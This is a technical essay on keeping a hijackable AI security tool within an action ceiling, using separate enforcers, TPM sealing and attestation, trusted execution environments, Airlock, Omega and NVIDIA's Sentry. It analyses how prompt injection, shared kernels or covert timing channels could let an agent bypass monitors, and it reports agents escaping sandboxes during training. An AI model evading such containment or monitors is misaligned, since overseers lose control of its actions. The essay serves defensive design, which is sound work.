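
### How much a second barrier is worth

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. The numbers in it are invented.

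Let a be the probability that someone subverts the tool in a given year, and let e be the probability that, having done so, they also subvert the enforcer. The probability that the limit fails in this way is a × e. If a is 0.2 and e is 0.05, that is 0.01. If the limit is in the tool's own compromise domain, subverting the tool also defeats the limit, so e is 1 and the probability is 0.2.

It would be a mistake to estimate e by asking how often attackers break enforcers in general. The enforcer faces someone who has just beaten the tool, and the same trick may work again. Let s be the probability that it does. Otherwise, let the attacker find a fresh way in with probability i. Then:

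e = s + (1 − s) × i

With a at 0.2 and i at 0.05, the results are:

| Probability that the same flaw works on both (s) | Probability that the enforcer then falls (e) | Probability that the ceiling fails (a × e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

A one-in-ten chance of a shared flaw nearly triples the risk. Starting from that row, an owner could pay for a much stronger enforcer that cuts i from 0.05 to 0.01, which would lower the risk to about 0.022. Halving s would lower it slightly further, to about 0.02, and might only require running the enforcer on a different operating system.

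Shared flaws can be hard to spot. The tool and the enforcer may use the same software library, take updates from the same vendor or be managed by the same administrator. They may also share a mistaken assumption, which is why CrowdStrike's Content Validator approved the faulty file in 2024. An enforcer that used a second copy of the tool's language model to approve actions would have an s close to 1 against prompt injection.

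NIST's catalogue recommends using different technologies for different components, so that one attack is less likely to work on all of them. For filters on especially sensitive data, it defines independence as a different code base with different supporting libraries. It also warns that diversity adds complexity, which can cause mistakes.

The calculation also helps answer the objection that a separate enforcer only moves the attack surface. The enforcer has its own settings, keys, updates and administrators. Each is a new place to attack, so by a simple count the hospital ends up with more entry points.

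A simple count is a poor guide, though. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that uninstalling security software reduces the attack surface without necessarily improving security. The relevant measure here is how easily an attacker can reach the components that the ceiling depends on. After separation, the ceiling no longer depends on the model or anything that reads hostile text, but it does depend on the enforcer's own support systems.

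Let d be the probability that someone breaks the enforcer without going through the tool, perhaps by stealing its administrator's password. The limit now fails with probability at most a × e + d, compared with at least a when it sat beside the tool. In the row where s is 0.1, separation is sure to help if d is below 0.171. A carefully run enforcer should easily meet that condition, but one with a settings page that half the IT department can open might not.

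### Where hardware adds something

Anderson recommended hardware, but mainly for speed. According to the report's second volume, a software check might be enough for some systems, but those whose users could write any program would need something faster. The panel also considered virtual machines, and wanted the Air Force to look at spreading an operating system's functions over physically separate computers. Modern enforcers can be put in much the same places.

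| Where the enforcer runs | What an attacker who controls the tool still has to break | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another process on the same machine | The kernel's separation between programs | No protection if the tool controls the kernel |
| Another virtual machine on the same computer | The hypervisor, or the account that manages it | Both depend on one computer and often one team |
| A remote server under other administrators | The server, or its administrators' accounts | The tool needs a working connection |
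| Trusted hardware, such as a protected chip in the machine | The hardware's protection, its firmware or its keys | Flaws are hard to repair, and owners must trust the maker |

NIST says hardware enforcement has "greater strength of mechanism" than software enforcement, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible when both would run on the same machine, because an attacker who controls the kernel can rewrite ordinary software there but not a circuit. However, trusted hardware usually contains software of its own, and researchers have broken several kinds of trusted hardware.

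The advantage of hardware enforcement over a remote server is much less clear. The server already has its own processor, memory and kernel, and the tool can reach it only by sending messages. A remote server run by a different team would probably be enough for the example hospital, because the hospital's tool acts through a central console, the machines are on one network, and nobody outside the hospital needs technical proof of how the enforcer works.

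Hardware becomes important in a few situations, such as when the tool controls its host's kernel and the enforcer has to run on that host, because ordinary software there cannot enforce the limit. Even then, the hardware can block an action only if the action has to pass through it to take effect. A protected network card could stop the machine from sending commands, but a chip that only signs approvals could not stop a kernel driver from crashing the machine.

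Equipment in the field, such as a ship or a remote power station, is a second case. It may lose its connection for days, and an enemy might get physical access to it. If a distant server enforces the limit, the tool must either stop working when the connection fails or continue without a limit.

The third is a customer, insurer or regulator who doesn't want to take the operator's word for it. Having two separate teams at the hospital might reassure its managers, but an outsider can't easily tell what software either team is running. Some hardware can sign a statement of what software it loaded, which the outsider can then check.

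### The Therac-25

The best-known case of replacing hardware limits with software is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the 1980s. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or aim a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if the set-up was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the checks.

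Between 1985 and 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard account in 1993, described two software errors. If an operator corrected a typing mistake too quickly, the machine could miss the change and fire the strong beam with the wrong equipment in place. The other error involved a counter that returned to zero after reaching 255. The software checked the equipment's position only when the counter was above zero, so it skipped the check each time the counter rolled over.

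After the Therac-25 accidents, a physicist found that the Therac-20 had the same software error, triggered by an operator's typing. On the Therac-20 it had only blown fuses, because the hardware stopped the beam.

The comparison is unusually good evidence because the same mistake occurred with and without an independent interlock. But the interlock was both separate from the software and made of hardware, so we can't tell from this case which of the two protected the Therac-20's patients. The interlock also checked something physical, the position of a turntable, which a switch can detect. To detect that a tool has isolated 20 machines in the past hour, trusted hardware would have to run a program that keeps count, and that program could contain a bug like the one in the Therac-25's counter.

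### CrowdStrike's alternative in software

CrowdStrike treats its test agents as untrusted code because they practise attacking. It contains them with seven layers of control and no special security chip.

The outer layers are a separate network that blocks most outgoing traffic, and a dedicated virtual machine. Inside the virtual machine, containers keep groups of programs apart, and a sandbox called ward limits each agent to particular files and network addresses. Two other programs check the agent's commands and its calls to other software. The last layer limits the agent's requests, running time and spending.

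These caps come close to an action ceiling. When an agent reaches a cap, the system refuses its action, and only a person can raise the cap. If the person doesn't answer in time, the request fails. An agent that keeps hitting a cap is flagged for review.

CrowdStrike calls the layers independent and expects the others to catch a failure in any one of them. This seems to overstate their independence. The containers and ward both rely on the kernel inside the virtual machine, so one kernel flaw could defeat both, and containment would then depend on the virtual machine and the network. CrowdStrike acknowledges that ward cannot withstand a kernel exploit. It also admits that an unforeseen way of acting would bypass both programs that check actions, and that some experiments run with some layers switched off.

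CrowdStrike says none of its offensive agents has ever escaped. Anderson's panel gave a good reason not to treat this kind of evidence as proof of security. Teams that try to break into a system can reveal flaws, but if they fail, the system's security is still unknown.

The design is still a serious alternative to special hardware, because it puts several barriers between the agent and anything valuable. It's less useful as a model for live defence, because the hospital's tool has to reach real targets rather than the simulated ones a test agent can use in a disposable machine.

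CrowdStrike has a commercial reason to favour software, since it sells products for governing AI agents and promotes them at the end of its article. Hardware vendors have the opposite interest. Camellia Chan, who runs the hardware-based security company X-PHY, argues in *AI agents are inside the enterprise*, an August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, that guardrails, permissions and monitoring will eventually fail and that companies need protection at the hardware level.

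Chan's main evidence is that breaches of laptops and servers continued until security chips and hardware checks at start-up became widespread. But breaches have continued since then, so the history doesn't show how much the chips helped. Neither Chan nor CrowdStrike reports a trial comparing software and hardware limits on the same agent facing the same attacks.

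## Roots of trust and attestation

Suppose the example hospital puts its enforcer on a separate server and sets its sensors to accept only commands signed by the enforcer. An intruder with an administrator's password could still replace the enforcer with a version that approves everything, or raise the limit in its settings from 20 isolations an hour to 2,000. A fake enforcer can report the same version as the real one when queried, so the hospital needs evidence the intruder's software cannot alter.

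The usual source of that evidence is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and a record of the software a computer has loaded. A TPM may be a separate chip or code that runs in a special mode on the main processor. Either way, the rest of the computer can interact with it only through a fixed set of commands. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body, publishes the TPM standard.

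### Measurement, storage and reporting

TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines roots of trust as components that people have to trust because they could not detect any misbehaviour. It requires three in every trusted computer:

- The root of trust for measurement starts the record. When the computer resets, the processor begins with a small piece of code that identifies itself to the TPM and then measures the next piece.
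- The root of trust for storage keeps the record, along with secret keys, in memory that only the TPM can reach.
- The root of trust for reporting signs statements about what that memory contains.

A TPM stores and reports measurements but does not take them. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that another component has to supply them. If that component supplies false measurements, even a sound TPM will store and sign them. For this reason, a computer's manufacturer can issue a certificate stating that the machine contains a genuine TPM, a root of trust for measurement and a trusted path between them.

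Nobody can confirm by watching a root of trust that it is behaving properly, so a buyer can only find out how the manufacturer built it and whether competent experts have evaluated it. The hospital therefore still depends on Anderson's assumption that the hardware works, but that assumption now covers only a few small components and their manufacturers.

### Secure boot and measured boot

When a computer starts, firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, which loads everything else. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) describes two ways to protect this sequence.

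Secure boot checks each stage before running it:

1. The root of trust checks the firmware's signature against keys stored in the computer.
2. The firmware checks the bootloader's signature, and the bootloader checks the kernel's.
3. If a check fails, the computer usually stops, and an administrator has to investigate.

Measured boot records each stage and runs it whatever it is:

1. The root of trust computes a hash of the firmware, called a measurement, and sends it to the TPM.
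2. The firmware then starts, and measures the bootloader before handing over control.
3. The bootloader does the same for the kernel. The hospital could continue the chain by having the kernel measure the enforcer and its ceiling file.

Secure boot would stop a fake kernel that lacked a valid signature. However, it accepts anything with a valid, unrevoked signature, which may include an old version with a known flaw, and it often doesn't check settings files. Measured boot would let the fake kernel run but leave evidence of it. TCG's stated philosophy is that a computer may enter any state, even an insecure one, but must report it accurately. Many systems, including Windows, combine the two methods.

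### Why a loaded component cannot erase its trace

The current generation of TPMs has 24 registers for measurements, each with room for a single hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. Apart from a reset, the only way to change one is an operation called extend:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end.

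Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose H multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0.

| What the computer loads, with measurements | Register after each step |
|---|---|
| Bootloader (12), kernel (35), enforcer (48) | 12, 19, 81 |
| Kernel (35), bootloader (12), enforcer (48) | 35, 57, 47 |
| Bootloader (12), malicious kernel (90), enforcer (48) | 12, 74, 66 |

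The top two rows have the same measurements in a different order, and they end at different values.

In the last row, the genuine bootloader measures the malicious kernel before running it. Once the kernel is running, it can report false measurements for everything loaded after it. For example, it could load a fake enforcer and send the TPM the genuine one's measurement, 48. But the register already holds 74, so it ends at 66, not the expected 81.

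To hide, the malicious kernel would need to add a measurement that turns 74 back into 19. This is easy with the toy function, where a measurement of 1 works (74 × 7 + 1 = 519). With a real hash function, finding such a measurement is infeasible, so the kernel can add to the record but cannot return it to the value it would otherwise have had.

Restarting the computer clears the registers, but it also starts the chain again from the root of trust. Software can reset some registers with a command, so the hospital should use one that only a restart clears. This protection depends on the hardware working as designed. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks that reset certain TPMs while the computer kept running and then entered false measurements.

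A final value like 81 doesn't show what the computer loaded, so the computer also keeps an event log that lists each measurement. The log is outside the TPM, so an intruder can edit it, but anyone who repeats the calculation from the edited log will get a value that doesn't match the register.

### Tying the ceiling to a key

Recording a changed ceiling does not stop the tool from using it, but the hospital can do so by making the tool's power to act depend on the record, using a TPM feature called sealing. *Hello Again* (2026) explains that the TPM encrypts data so that only the same TPM can decrypt it, and only when certain conditions hold. The conditions can include particular register values.

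*Not Discrete Enough* (2026) describes how BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, uses sealing to unlock a disk without a password. BitLocker seals the disk's key to TPM registers 7 and 11. Register 7 records the secure boot settings, and register 11 must still be at its starting value. When the computer starts, Windows requests the key, and the TPM releases it only if both registers match the expected values. Windows then extends register 11, so no program that runs later can get the key in the same way.

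The hospital could protect its command-signing key similarly:

1. Before starting the enforcer, the kernel measures the program and its ceiling file into a register.
2. The enforcer asks the TPM for the key.
3. The TPM releases the key only if the register holds the value for the approved program and the approved file.
4. The enforcer extends the register, which locks the key away from later programs.
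5. The sensors ignore any command without that key's signature.

If an intruder changes the limit in the file from 20 to 2,000, the file's hash changes, the register ends at a different value, and the enforcer cannot get its key after the next restart. The tool can't exceed the original limit, but it also can't isolate anything until staff restore the file.

This works only if the enforcer uses the same copy of the file that the kernel measured. If it rereads the file later, it may pick up edits the intruder made after start-up. The running total must be kept outside the file, because it changes with every action and would change the file's hash. Anyone who can seal the key to a new set of values can raise the ceiling, so neither the tool nor its administrators should have that power. *KNOX* (2026), a system for restricting generative models, addresses a related risk by signing each policy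 together with hashes of its source material, so that nobody can later swap in a more permissive policy.

After step 3, a copy of the key is in the enforcer's memory, where an intruder who controls the kernel could read it. TCG's standard also allows the key to stay in the TPM, which uses it to sign only while the registers hold the right values. But the enforcer needs the key all day, so under this arrangement it cannot extend the register after start-up, and an intruder who took over the kernel could send the TPM commands to sign. Neither arrangement is safe if the deciding software controls the same kernel, so the enforcer needs its own machine or a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine.

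Sealing can also fail without an attack. A routine kernel update changes the measurements, and unless staff have prepared for it, the enforcer will restart without its key. Lacko and Švenda tested Linux systems with software from 2020 to 2025 and found no common pattern in how they used the registers. On some, inconsistent measurements of start-up services prevented reliable disk decryption. A hospital with the same problem could lose its automatic defences after an ordinary restart.

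One remedy is to record who signed each program instead of its exact hash, so that an update from the same vendor leaves the register unchanged. But an older version from that vendor with a known flaw also leaves it unchanged, and TCG notes that owners often need a way to revoke particular versions as well.

### Remote attestation

Sealing lets a computer's own TPM check the computer's state, and attestation lets someone elsewhere check it too. For example, an insurer might cover the hospital's tool only if the tool's enforcer is an approved version with an approved ceiling.

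The manufacturer gives each TPM a unique endorsement key and a certificate for that key. According to *Peacock* (2026), a TPM can't use this key to sign reports about itself, so it creates a separate attestation key. To confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM, a certificate authority sends a challenge that only the TPM with that endorsement key can decrypt. The TPM returns the answer only if it also holds the attestation key. The authority then certifies the attestation key.

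The check itself goes as follows:

1. The insurer sends the hospital's server a nonce, which is an unpredictable number.
2. The TPM signs a statement, called a quote, that covers the nonce and a digest of the chosen registers.
3. The server returns the quote with its certificates and event log.
4. The insurer checks the signature, then follows the certificates back to a manufacturer it trusts.
5. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent. This rules out an old quote from before the intruder arrived.
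6. It recalculates the register values from the log and checks them against the quote.
7. It compares the log's entries with reference values, which are the known hashes of approved software and settings.

An intruder might write a fake quote and ask the TPM to sign it as ordinary data. The standard prevents this by starting every genuine quote with a fixed marker and barring the TPM from using an attestation key to sign outside data that begins with that marker. An intruder who stole the attestation key could bypass this protection and sign anything without the TPM.

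Others besides the insurer can check attestation. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that equipment such as a power grid could accept commands only from devices that pass attestation, and the hospital's sensors could follow the same rule. Perez and Lamberger propose withholding an agent's credentials until the agent passes attestation, in *Agentic AI Identity Management Needs a Hardware Root of Trust* (2026). They work for NXP, a chip company that would benefit from the idea, but the idea is a natural extension of sealing. The decision to release a key moves from the local TPM to a remote service, where the list of approved versions can be updated without a visit to every machine.

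### A flawed enforcer that passes every check

A successful attestation is good evidence that genuine hardware loaded a particular program with particular settings. It is not evidence that the program works.

Suppose the hospital's enforcer mistakenly counts isolations by clock hour instead of over the previous 60 minutes, and somebody discovers this a month after installation. The enforcer still passes attestation because the insurer calculated its reference values from the flawed program. A corrected version will fail until the insurer adds its hash to the list. Attestation does help with the repair, because it identifies every server still running the old version. The insurer can then remove that version's hash.

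*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the same gap with real software. The researchers ran an AI agent and a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor protects from the operating system. Each response carried a signed statement that the guardrail had run. Verification caught every attempt at tampering when the researchers changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, altered the signed statement in 100 and altered the response in another 100.

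One version of the unmodified guardrail used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. The attestation was valid whether or not the guardrail classified a message correctly. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such an attestation as proof of safety.

They also found that publishing the guardrail's code, which users need in order to check it, lets a dishonest developer study it and practise getting harmful text past it. This matters less for an enforcer that only counts, because it makes no judgements that could be manipulated. A more serious warning for the hospital is that the agent ran in the same protected area as the guardrail. If a flaw let the agent execute commands there, it could bypass the guardrail while the measurements stayed correct.

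Attestation also does not show whether the ceiling is sensible. A file that permits 5,000 isolations an hour will pass if its hash is on the approved list. The hash identifies the file without revealing its contents, so the insurer has to read the file and decide whether the limits are reasonable. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that verifying an agent's hardware is not enough to govern it, and calls for "capability attestation" as well. Measuring the ceiling file partly meets this need, because it ties the evidence to a definite list of what the tool may do.

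An attacker can compromise even a correct enforcer with a sensible ceiling after it has started. Birkholz and colleagues note that a system's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence. Requesting another quote with a new nonce doesn't solve this, because the registers record what the computer loaded. If an intruder exploits a memory error in the running enforcer, the registers don't change, and the next quote looks just as good. Restarting the server would remove an intruder who exists only in memory, but the enforcer would still contain the error.

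Some researchers want to attest behaviour as well. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system for AI agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it has permission to do. This is closer to what the hospital wants to know. However, the component that observes the agent becomes part of the trusted computing base and needs its own protection.

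### BLADE-AGENT-HSM

*BLADE-AGENT-HSM*, a 2026 design, applies these mechanisms directly to an AI agent's authority. Its code is on the website of Burak Oktenli, who wrote the Modern War Institute article. "HSM" stands for hardware security module, a device that uses secret keys without releasing them.

The design ties the agent's authority tier, tool policy and audit ledger to TPM registers, along with the state of the device's tamper detection and a "spawn quorum", presumably the approval an agent needs before it can create others. A changed tool policy or a deleted ledger entry should produce an unexpected register value. A small program called AUTHREX-AGENT works alongside the device, and the host computer communicates with the device through only five commands. If engineers could build the design as described, this narrow interface would suit Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor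 be small enough to test completely.

An authority tier is harder to represent this way because it may go down and up again, and an ordinary register cannot return to an earlier value without a reset. If the hospital reduced its tool's authority during an investigation and later restored it, the register would hold a new value, and a key sealed to the original one would stay locked. TCG's standard allows special registers that hold a current state instead of a history. Its example is a lock whose register is zero when the door is closed and one when it is open. Such a register could track the tool's current authority, but the ledger would have to record past changes.

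So far, BLADE-AGENT-HSM exists only as a specification, hardware design files and an emulator that runs in a web browser. The project does not claim to have a working device, tests with hardware connected, certification, or measurements of whether the device would leak its keys through side channels such as power use or timing.

The emulator comes with repeatable tests, which can reveal mistakes in the rules, such as a sequence of commands that gives an agent more authority than it should have. It also compares the hardware-backed design with a software-only one, but ordinary software simulates the hardware, so the result depends on assuming that a real device would resist tampering.

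## Where the enforcer can run

A separate server would suit the example hospital, but some owners must run the enforcer on the same computer as the tool, or on a computer that another company controls. In those cases the enforcer could run in a protected area of the main processor, on a processor in the network card, or in a separate device that signs commands. An owner comparing these placements needs to know what a hijacked tool can still reach, who else they must trust, and whether the tool can bypass the enforcer.

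### What a trusted execution environment protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes the access that the kernel and hypervisor normally have to the memory of the software they run. The processor marks some memory as private and blocks access from outside the protected area, and most designs also encrypt that memory. When the protected code pauses, the processor hides the values the code was using.

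Four designs dominate:

| Design | What it protects | What maintains the boundary, besides the processor's circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program, called an enclave | Intel's built-in processor code |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | A small program that Intel writes and signs |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Firmware on a security processor inside the chip |
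| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, called a realm | Two layers of firmware, one of which manages the realms |

An enforcer made of a few lists and counters would fit in a tiny SGX enclave, with no kernel inside the boundary. But an enclave cannot use the network or disk by itself, so it has to pass its messages through the untrusted kernel outside. The other three designs provide confidential virtual machines, which can run existing software with few changes but require the owner to trust a complete kernel inside the boundary.

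Under all four designs, the host (the computer's main operating system and hypervisor) decides when the protected code runs. A malicious host can't read the hospital's counter, but it can stop the enforcer. If the hospital's sensors accept only signed commands, stopping the enforcer disables the tool without raising its limits. The owner must also trust the chipmaker, and most designs offer limited protection against someone with physical access to the machine.

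### Why one protected area is not enough

Suppose the hospital rents a cloud computer and puts its whole tool, including the counter that limits isolations, in one confidential virtual machine. An intruder who controls the cloud company's hypervisor can no longer read the tool's passwords or reset the counter.

The tool can still reset the counter, because everything in that virtual machine shares one kernel and the hardware is designed only to block access from outside. If hidden text in an email leads the tool to run a command as an administrator, the command can rewrite the counter as easily as it could on an unprotected computer. The guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested had the same weakness, because it ran in the same protected area as its agent.

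So a TEE can protect the limit from the tool only if a boundary also runs between the two.

### Airlock's two virtual machines

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses Arm CCA to run the enforcer in its own confidential virtual machine. The researchers, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, wrote the paper in November, after OpenAI had reported several agents escaping their sandboxes during training.

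The workload machine holds the agent, its tools and any other agents it starts. The Airlock machine holds the enforcer. The two machines cannot read each other's private memory, and the host cannot read the private memory of either.

This separation would achieve little if the agent could use the network without the enforcer's approval. A virtual machine normally reaches the network and disk through virtual devices. Each has a driver inside the virtual machine and a backend, usually on the host, that carries out the driver's requests. Airlock gives the workload machine only two such devices, one for network connections and one for files, and runs both backends in the Airlock machine. The two machines exchange data through a block of memory that the CCA firmware lets only them access. The firmware also stops the workload machine from sharing memory with the host. These restrictions cannot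 change once the firmware has accepted them. They specify each machine by a hash of its starting software, so the host can't substitute a fake enforcer.

When the agent wants to contact a website or another service:

1. A small program beside the agent, called the broker, intercepts the attempt and forwards it to the Airlock machine.
2. The supervisor, which makes the enforcer's decisions, checks the destination and the type of request against the owner's policy.
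3. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection from its own network interface.
4. The agent's request contains a fake password or key. The supervisor replaces it with the real one, but only for destinations that the owner has approved.
5. The supervisor relays data in both directions.

The broker runs in the workload machine, so a hijacked agent can take it over and send any request. This helps the agent little, because the supervisor checks each request as if an attacker had written it. The Airlock machine also opens all the connections between the two machines and accepts none from the workload side.

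Keeping the real credentials in the Airlock machine provides a second defence. If the agent found another way onto the network, it would have no password that other systems would accept. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge one leak, which can occur when a website's reply repeats the password that the supervisor added to the request. Public-key credentials reduce this risk because their owner proves possession of a secret without sending it.

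Airlock restricts file access in a similar way. The workload machine has no disk, so it requests every file from the Airlock machine, which checks each request against a list of permitted paths. A conventional sandbox enforces such a list in the kernel beneath the agent, so an agent that takes control of that kernel can bypass the list. Airlock's list would still apply, because it restricts the whole workload machine, including the kernel.

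### What Airlock leaves out

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may be malicious from the start, may control the workload machine's kernel, and may cooperate with a malicious host. They argue that even this attacker cannot exceed the file and network policies, read the stored credentials or alter the log of the agent's actions.

Their guarantees exclude several things:

- physical attacks, and flaws in the processor or its firmware;
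- denial of service;
- hidden signals to a cooperating host, which the agent could send by varying the timing or values of certain device settings that the host still handles;
- restoration of old disk contents, unless the owner adds separate protection;
- harmful use of a service that the policy permits.

The last exclusion matters most for a security tool. The hospital's tool needs its management console, so the policy has to permit access to it. A request to isolate 5,000 machines goes to the same address as a request to isolate one, and Airlock's policies cover destinations, request types and file paths but not the number of actions. The supervisor would be a good place to count actions, since it already reads requests and replaces the credentials in them. To count isolations, though, it would also have to interpret the console's commands, which would make it more complicated.

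### What Airlock has to trust

Airlock's trusted computing base includes the processor, both layers of CCA firmware and everything in the Airlock machine. That machine contains the supervisor, the policy checkers, the programs that serve the two virtual devices, the logging service and a Linux kernel.

The researchers added about 12,600 lines of code, at least 9,400 of them in trusted components. A careful team could review that much, but Linux has tens of millions of lines, of which any one computer uses only a fraction. Anderson's panel thought a much smaller operating system was too large to analyse. Airlock therefore does well on the panel's requirement that nothing bypass the monitor, but less well on the requirement that people be able to test it completely.

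The trusted kernel is also exposed to the agent. By default it processes the workload machine's network traffic itself, because this was faster than using a separate program. An attacker in the workload machine can therefore send malformed data straight to the kernel.

In the prototype, both machines run the same version of Linux. This raises s, the probability that one flaw works on both the tool and the enforcer, but s is still below 1 because many kernel flaws couldn't be reached through two virtual devices. A flaw in the code that both kernels use to exchange data could be serious, though. A smaller, different kernel in the Airlock machine would probably reduce this risk more than further work on the policies would.

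### What the second machine costs

The researchers could not buy a processor with CCA when they built Airlock. They used an emulator to confirm that Airlock worked, and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a cheap single-board computer that imitates CCA in software. They then gave 12 tasks to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. It did each task six times with everything in one confidential virtual machine and six times under Airlock.

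| Measurement | One machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local system time per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Total time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs | −12% |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs | +118% |

Local system time excludes time spent on the language model and remote services such as web search. The model accounted for more than 70% of the total time, so a large increase in local time made little difference to the user. These task times exclude Airlock's logging service, which added a few more seconds.

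The 7% figure is rough because the agent took different steps on different runs. On tasks that mainly used the disk, it finished 4% faster under Airlock, presumably by chance. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

Bulk transfers slowed more, with throughput between the two machines 51–70% lower than between two programs in one machine. Throughput still reached at least 4.1 gigabits per second, which is probably enough for the hospital's tool to read its logs, and the commands are short. File access slowed by at most 14% in most tests. The exception was a test that saved every small write to disk immediately, where the typical delay rose to two and a half times the original.

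All of these tests measure function or speed. The researchers did not put an attacker in the workload machine to see whether it could get out. They argue from the design that the system is secure, and the argument is fairly good because each step relies on a definite rule in the hardware or firmware. However, it depends on the new code following the design, and only a deliberate search would find any mistakes.

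Most owners couldn't install Airlock today. It needs changes to the CCA firmware, and versions for Intel and AMD processors would need those companies' cooperation. Abdollahi and colleagues expect AMD's design to be harder to adapt than Intel's.

### Omega's privilege levels

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, December 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs on AMD processors already in use. Omega keeps the agents and the enforcer in one confidential virtual machine but divides the machine internally.

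SEV-SNP lets software inside a confidential virtual machine run at different privilege levels, and the processor stops lower levels from reaching memory that belongs to higher ones. Omega uses three levels. A small monitor at the top sets up the others. An orchestrator in the middle starts the agents, intercepts their requests to tools and to each other, and checks them against the owner's policy. The agents and the language model run at the bottom. A hijacked agent therefore cannot rewrite the orchestrator's memory, even though both run in the same virtual machine.

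Bodea and colleagues chose one machine mainly for efficiency. A server can run only about 500 SEV-SNP virtual machines at once, and each took about 18 seconds to start in their tests. Putting many agents in one machine avoids both problems and cuts the delay in messages between agents more than tenfold. This would matter a great deal to a cloud company with thousands of agents, but not to the hospital, which has one tool.

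Omega was designed mainly to protect customers from a compromised cloud operator. It treats models, tools and other agents as untrusted until it has measured and validated them. After that, it assumes they behave as measured and is not designed to defend against their later compromise, such as when an attacker hijacks a security tool through a malicious email. Omega's privilege levels should help contain such an attack, but Airlock was built for this case.

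Omega reports a test with MCPSecBench, a set of simulated attacks on the protocol through which agents use tools. The policy checks prevented a range of these attacks while the agents kept working. This tests the policies, but provides much less evidence about whether an attacker could break through the privilege levels. The orchestrator is also more complicated than a counter, because it schedules agents and handles their messages as well as checking them.

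### An enforcer on the network card

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. A program on the card can inspect the computer's traffic. An intruder who controls the computer's kernel cannot reach that program unless the owner has let the computer administer the card.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, is promoting this arrangement. In September 2026, after agents had broken out of test environments at several AI companies, NVIDIA (2026) announced a platform with two layers of control. One layer, OpenShell, runs on the main processor, and the other, Sentry, runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU.

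NVIDIA's *OpenShell* keeps each agent in a sandbox and sends its network requests to a supervisor outside. The supervisor holds the real credentials and can let an agent read from a service but not change anything there. Airlock reuses this supervisor but runs it in a separate confidential virtual machine.

OpenShell also includes a "policy prover". According to a later description of the software (NVIDIA, 2026), the prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a limit the organisation has set. If they don't, it can produce an example of an action that the policy would wrongly allow. This would help the hospital catch a careless change to its settings. But the prover compares permissions, so the hospital would still need something else to count isolations.

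A sandbox's strength depends on where its parts run. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* for agent workspaces puts the agent, its tools and their execution environment in one virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* describes a second phase that adds a sandbox with a signed policy, which NVIDIA says survives a compromise of that machine's operating system. This can be true only of components outside the machine, because an intruder who controls the kernel could change the program that reads the policy, even without being able to forge a new one.

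Sentry is meant to supply a layer that is definitely outside. In *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA (2026) describes three main functions:

- A proxy called DOCA Tower sits between the agent and the outside world. It decrypts the agent's traffic, compares each request with the owner's rules and forwards what they allow.
- DOCA Argus reads the computer's memory from the card. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* explains that it looks only at structures belonging to the kernel, which include its records of running programs.
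- If either part finds a violation, Sentry can cut off the agent within milliseconds.

All the information on Sentry's performance comes from NVIDIA, which advertises enforcement at up to 800 gigabits per second and threat detection up to 1,000 times faster than one kind of software-only monitoring. Both figures are upper limits on speed, and neither measures how often Sentry would miss an attack or quarantine a tool that was behaving properly.

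The card can block only traffic that passes through it, and NVIDIA places it on the computer's only path to the language model. Cutting that path would stop a hijacked agent from getting further instructions from the model, but a script the agent had already started could keep running and isolate machines through any other network connection. The hospital would therefore have to send the tool's commands through the card as well and remove every other connection.

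Some actions never reach the network, so a proxy on the card can't block them. For example, a sensor on a domain controller can disable an account on that same machine. Argus might detect suspicious activity in memory, but probably only after the account was disabled. An intruder who controls the kernel can also alter the records that Argus reads, much as malware has long hidden from ordinary security software.

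Memory inspection also conflicts with confidential virtual machines, which are designed to stop anything outside from reading their memory. An owner who put the tool in one would ordinarily lose Sentry's memory inspection. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest a different combination for the future, in which the DPU takes over the Airlock machine's work and new hardware standards protect its link to the agent. They add that the design would have to leave no independent path around the DPU.

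### A module that signs only what the ceiling allows

A hardware security module (HSM), which never releases its keys, could control the tool's commands without handling its traffic. The hospital's sensors would accept only commands signed with a key inside the HSM.

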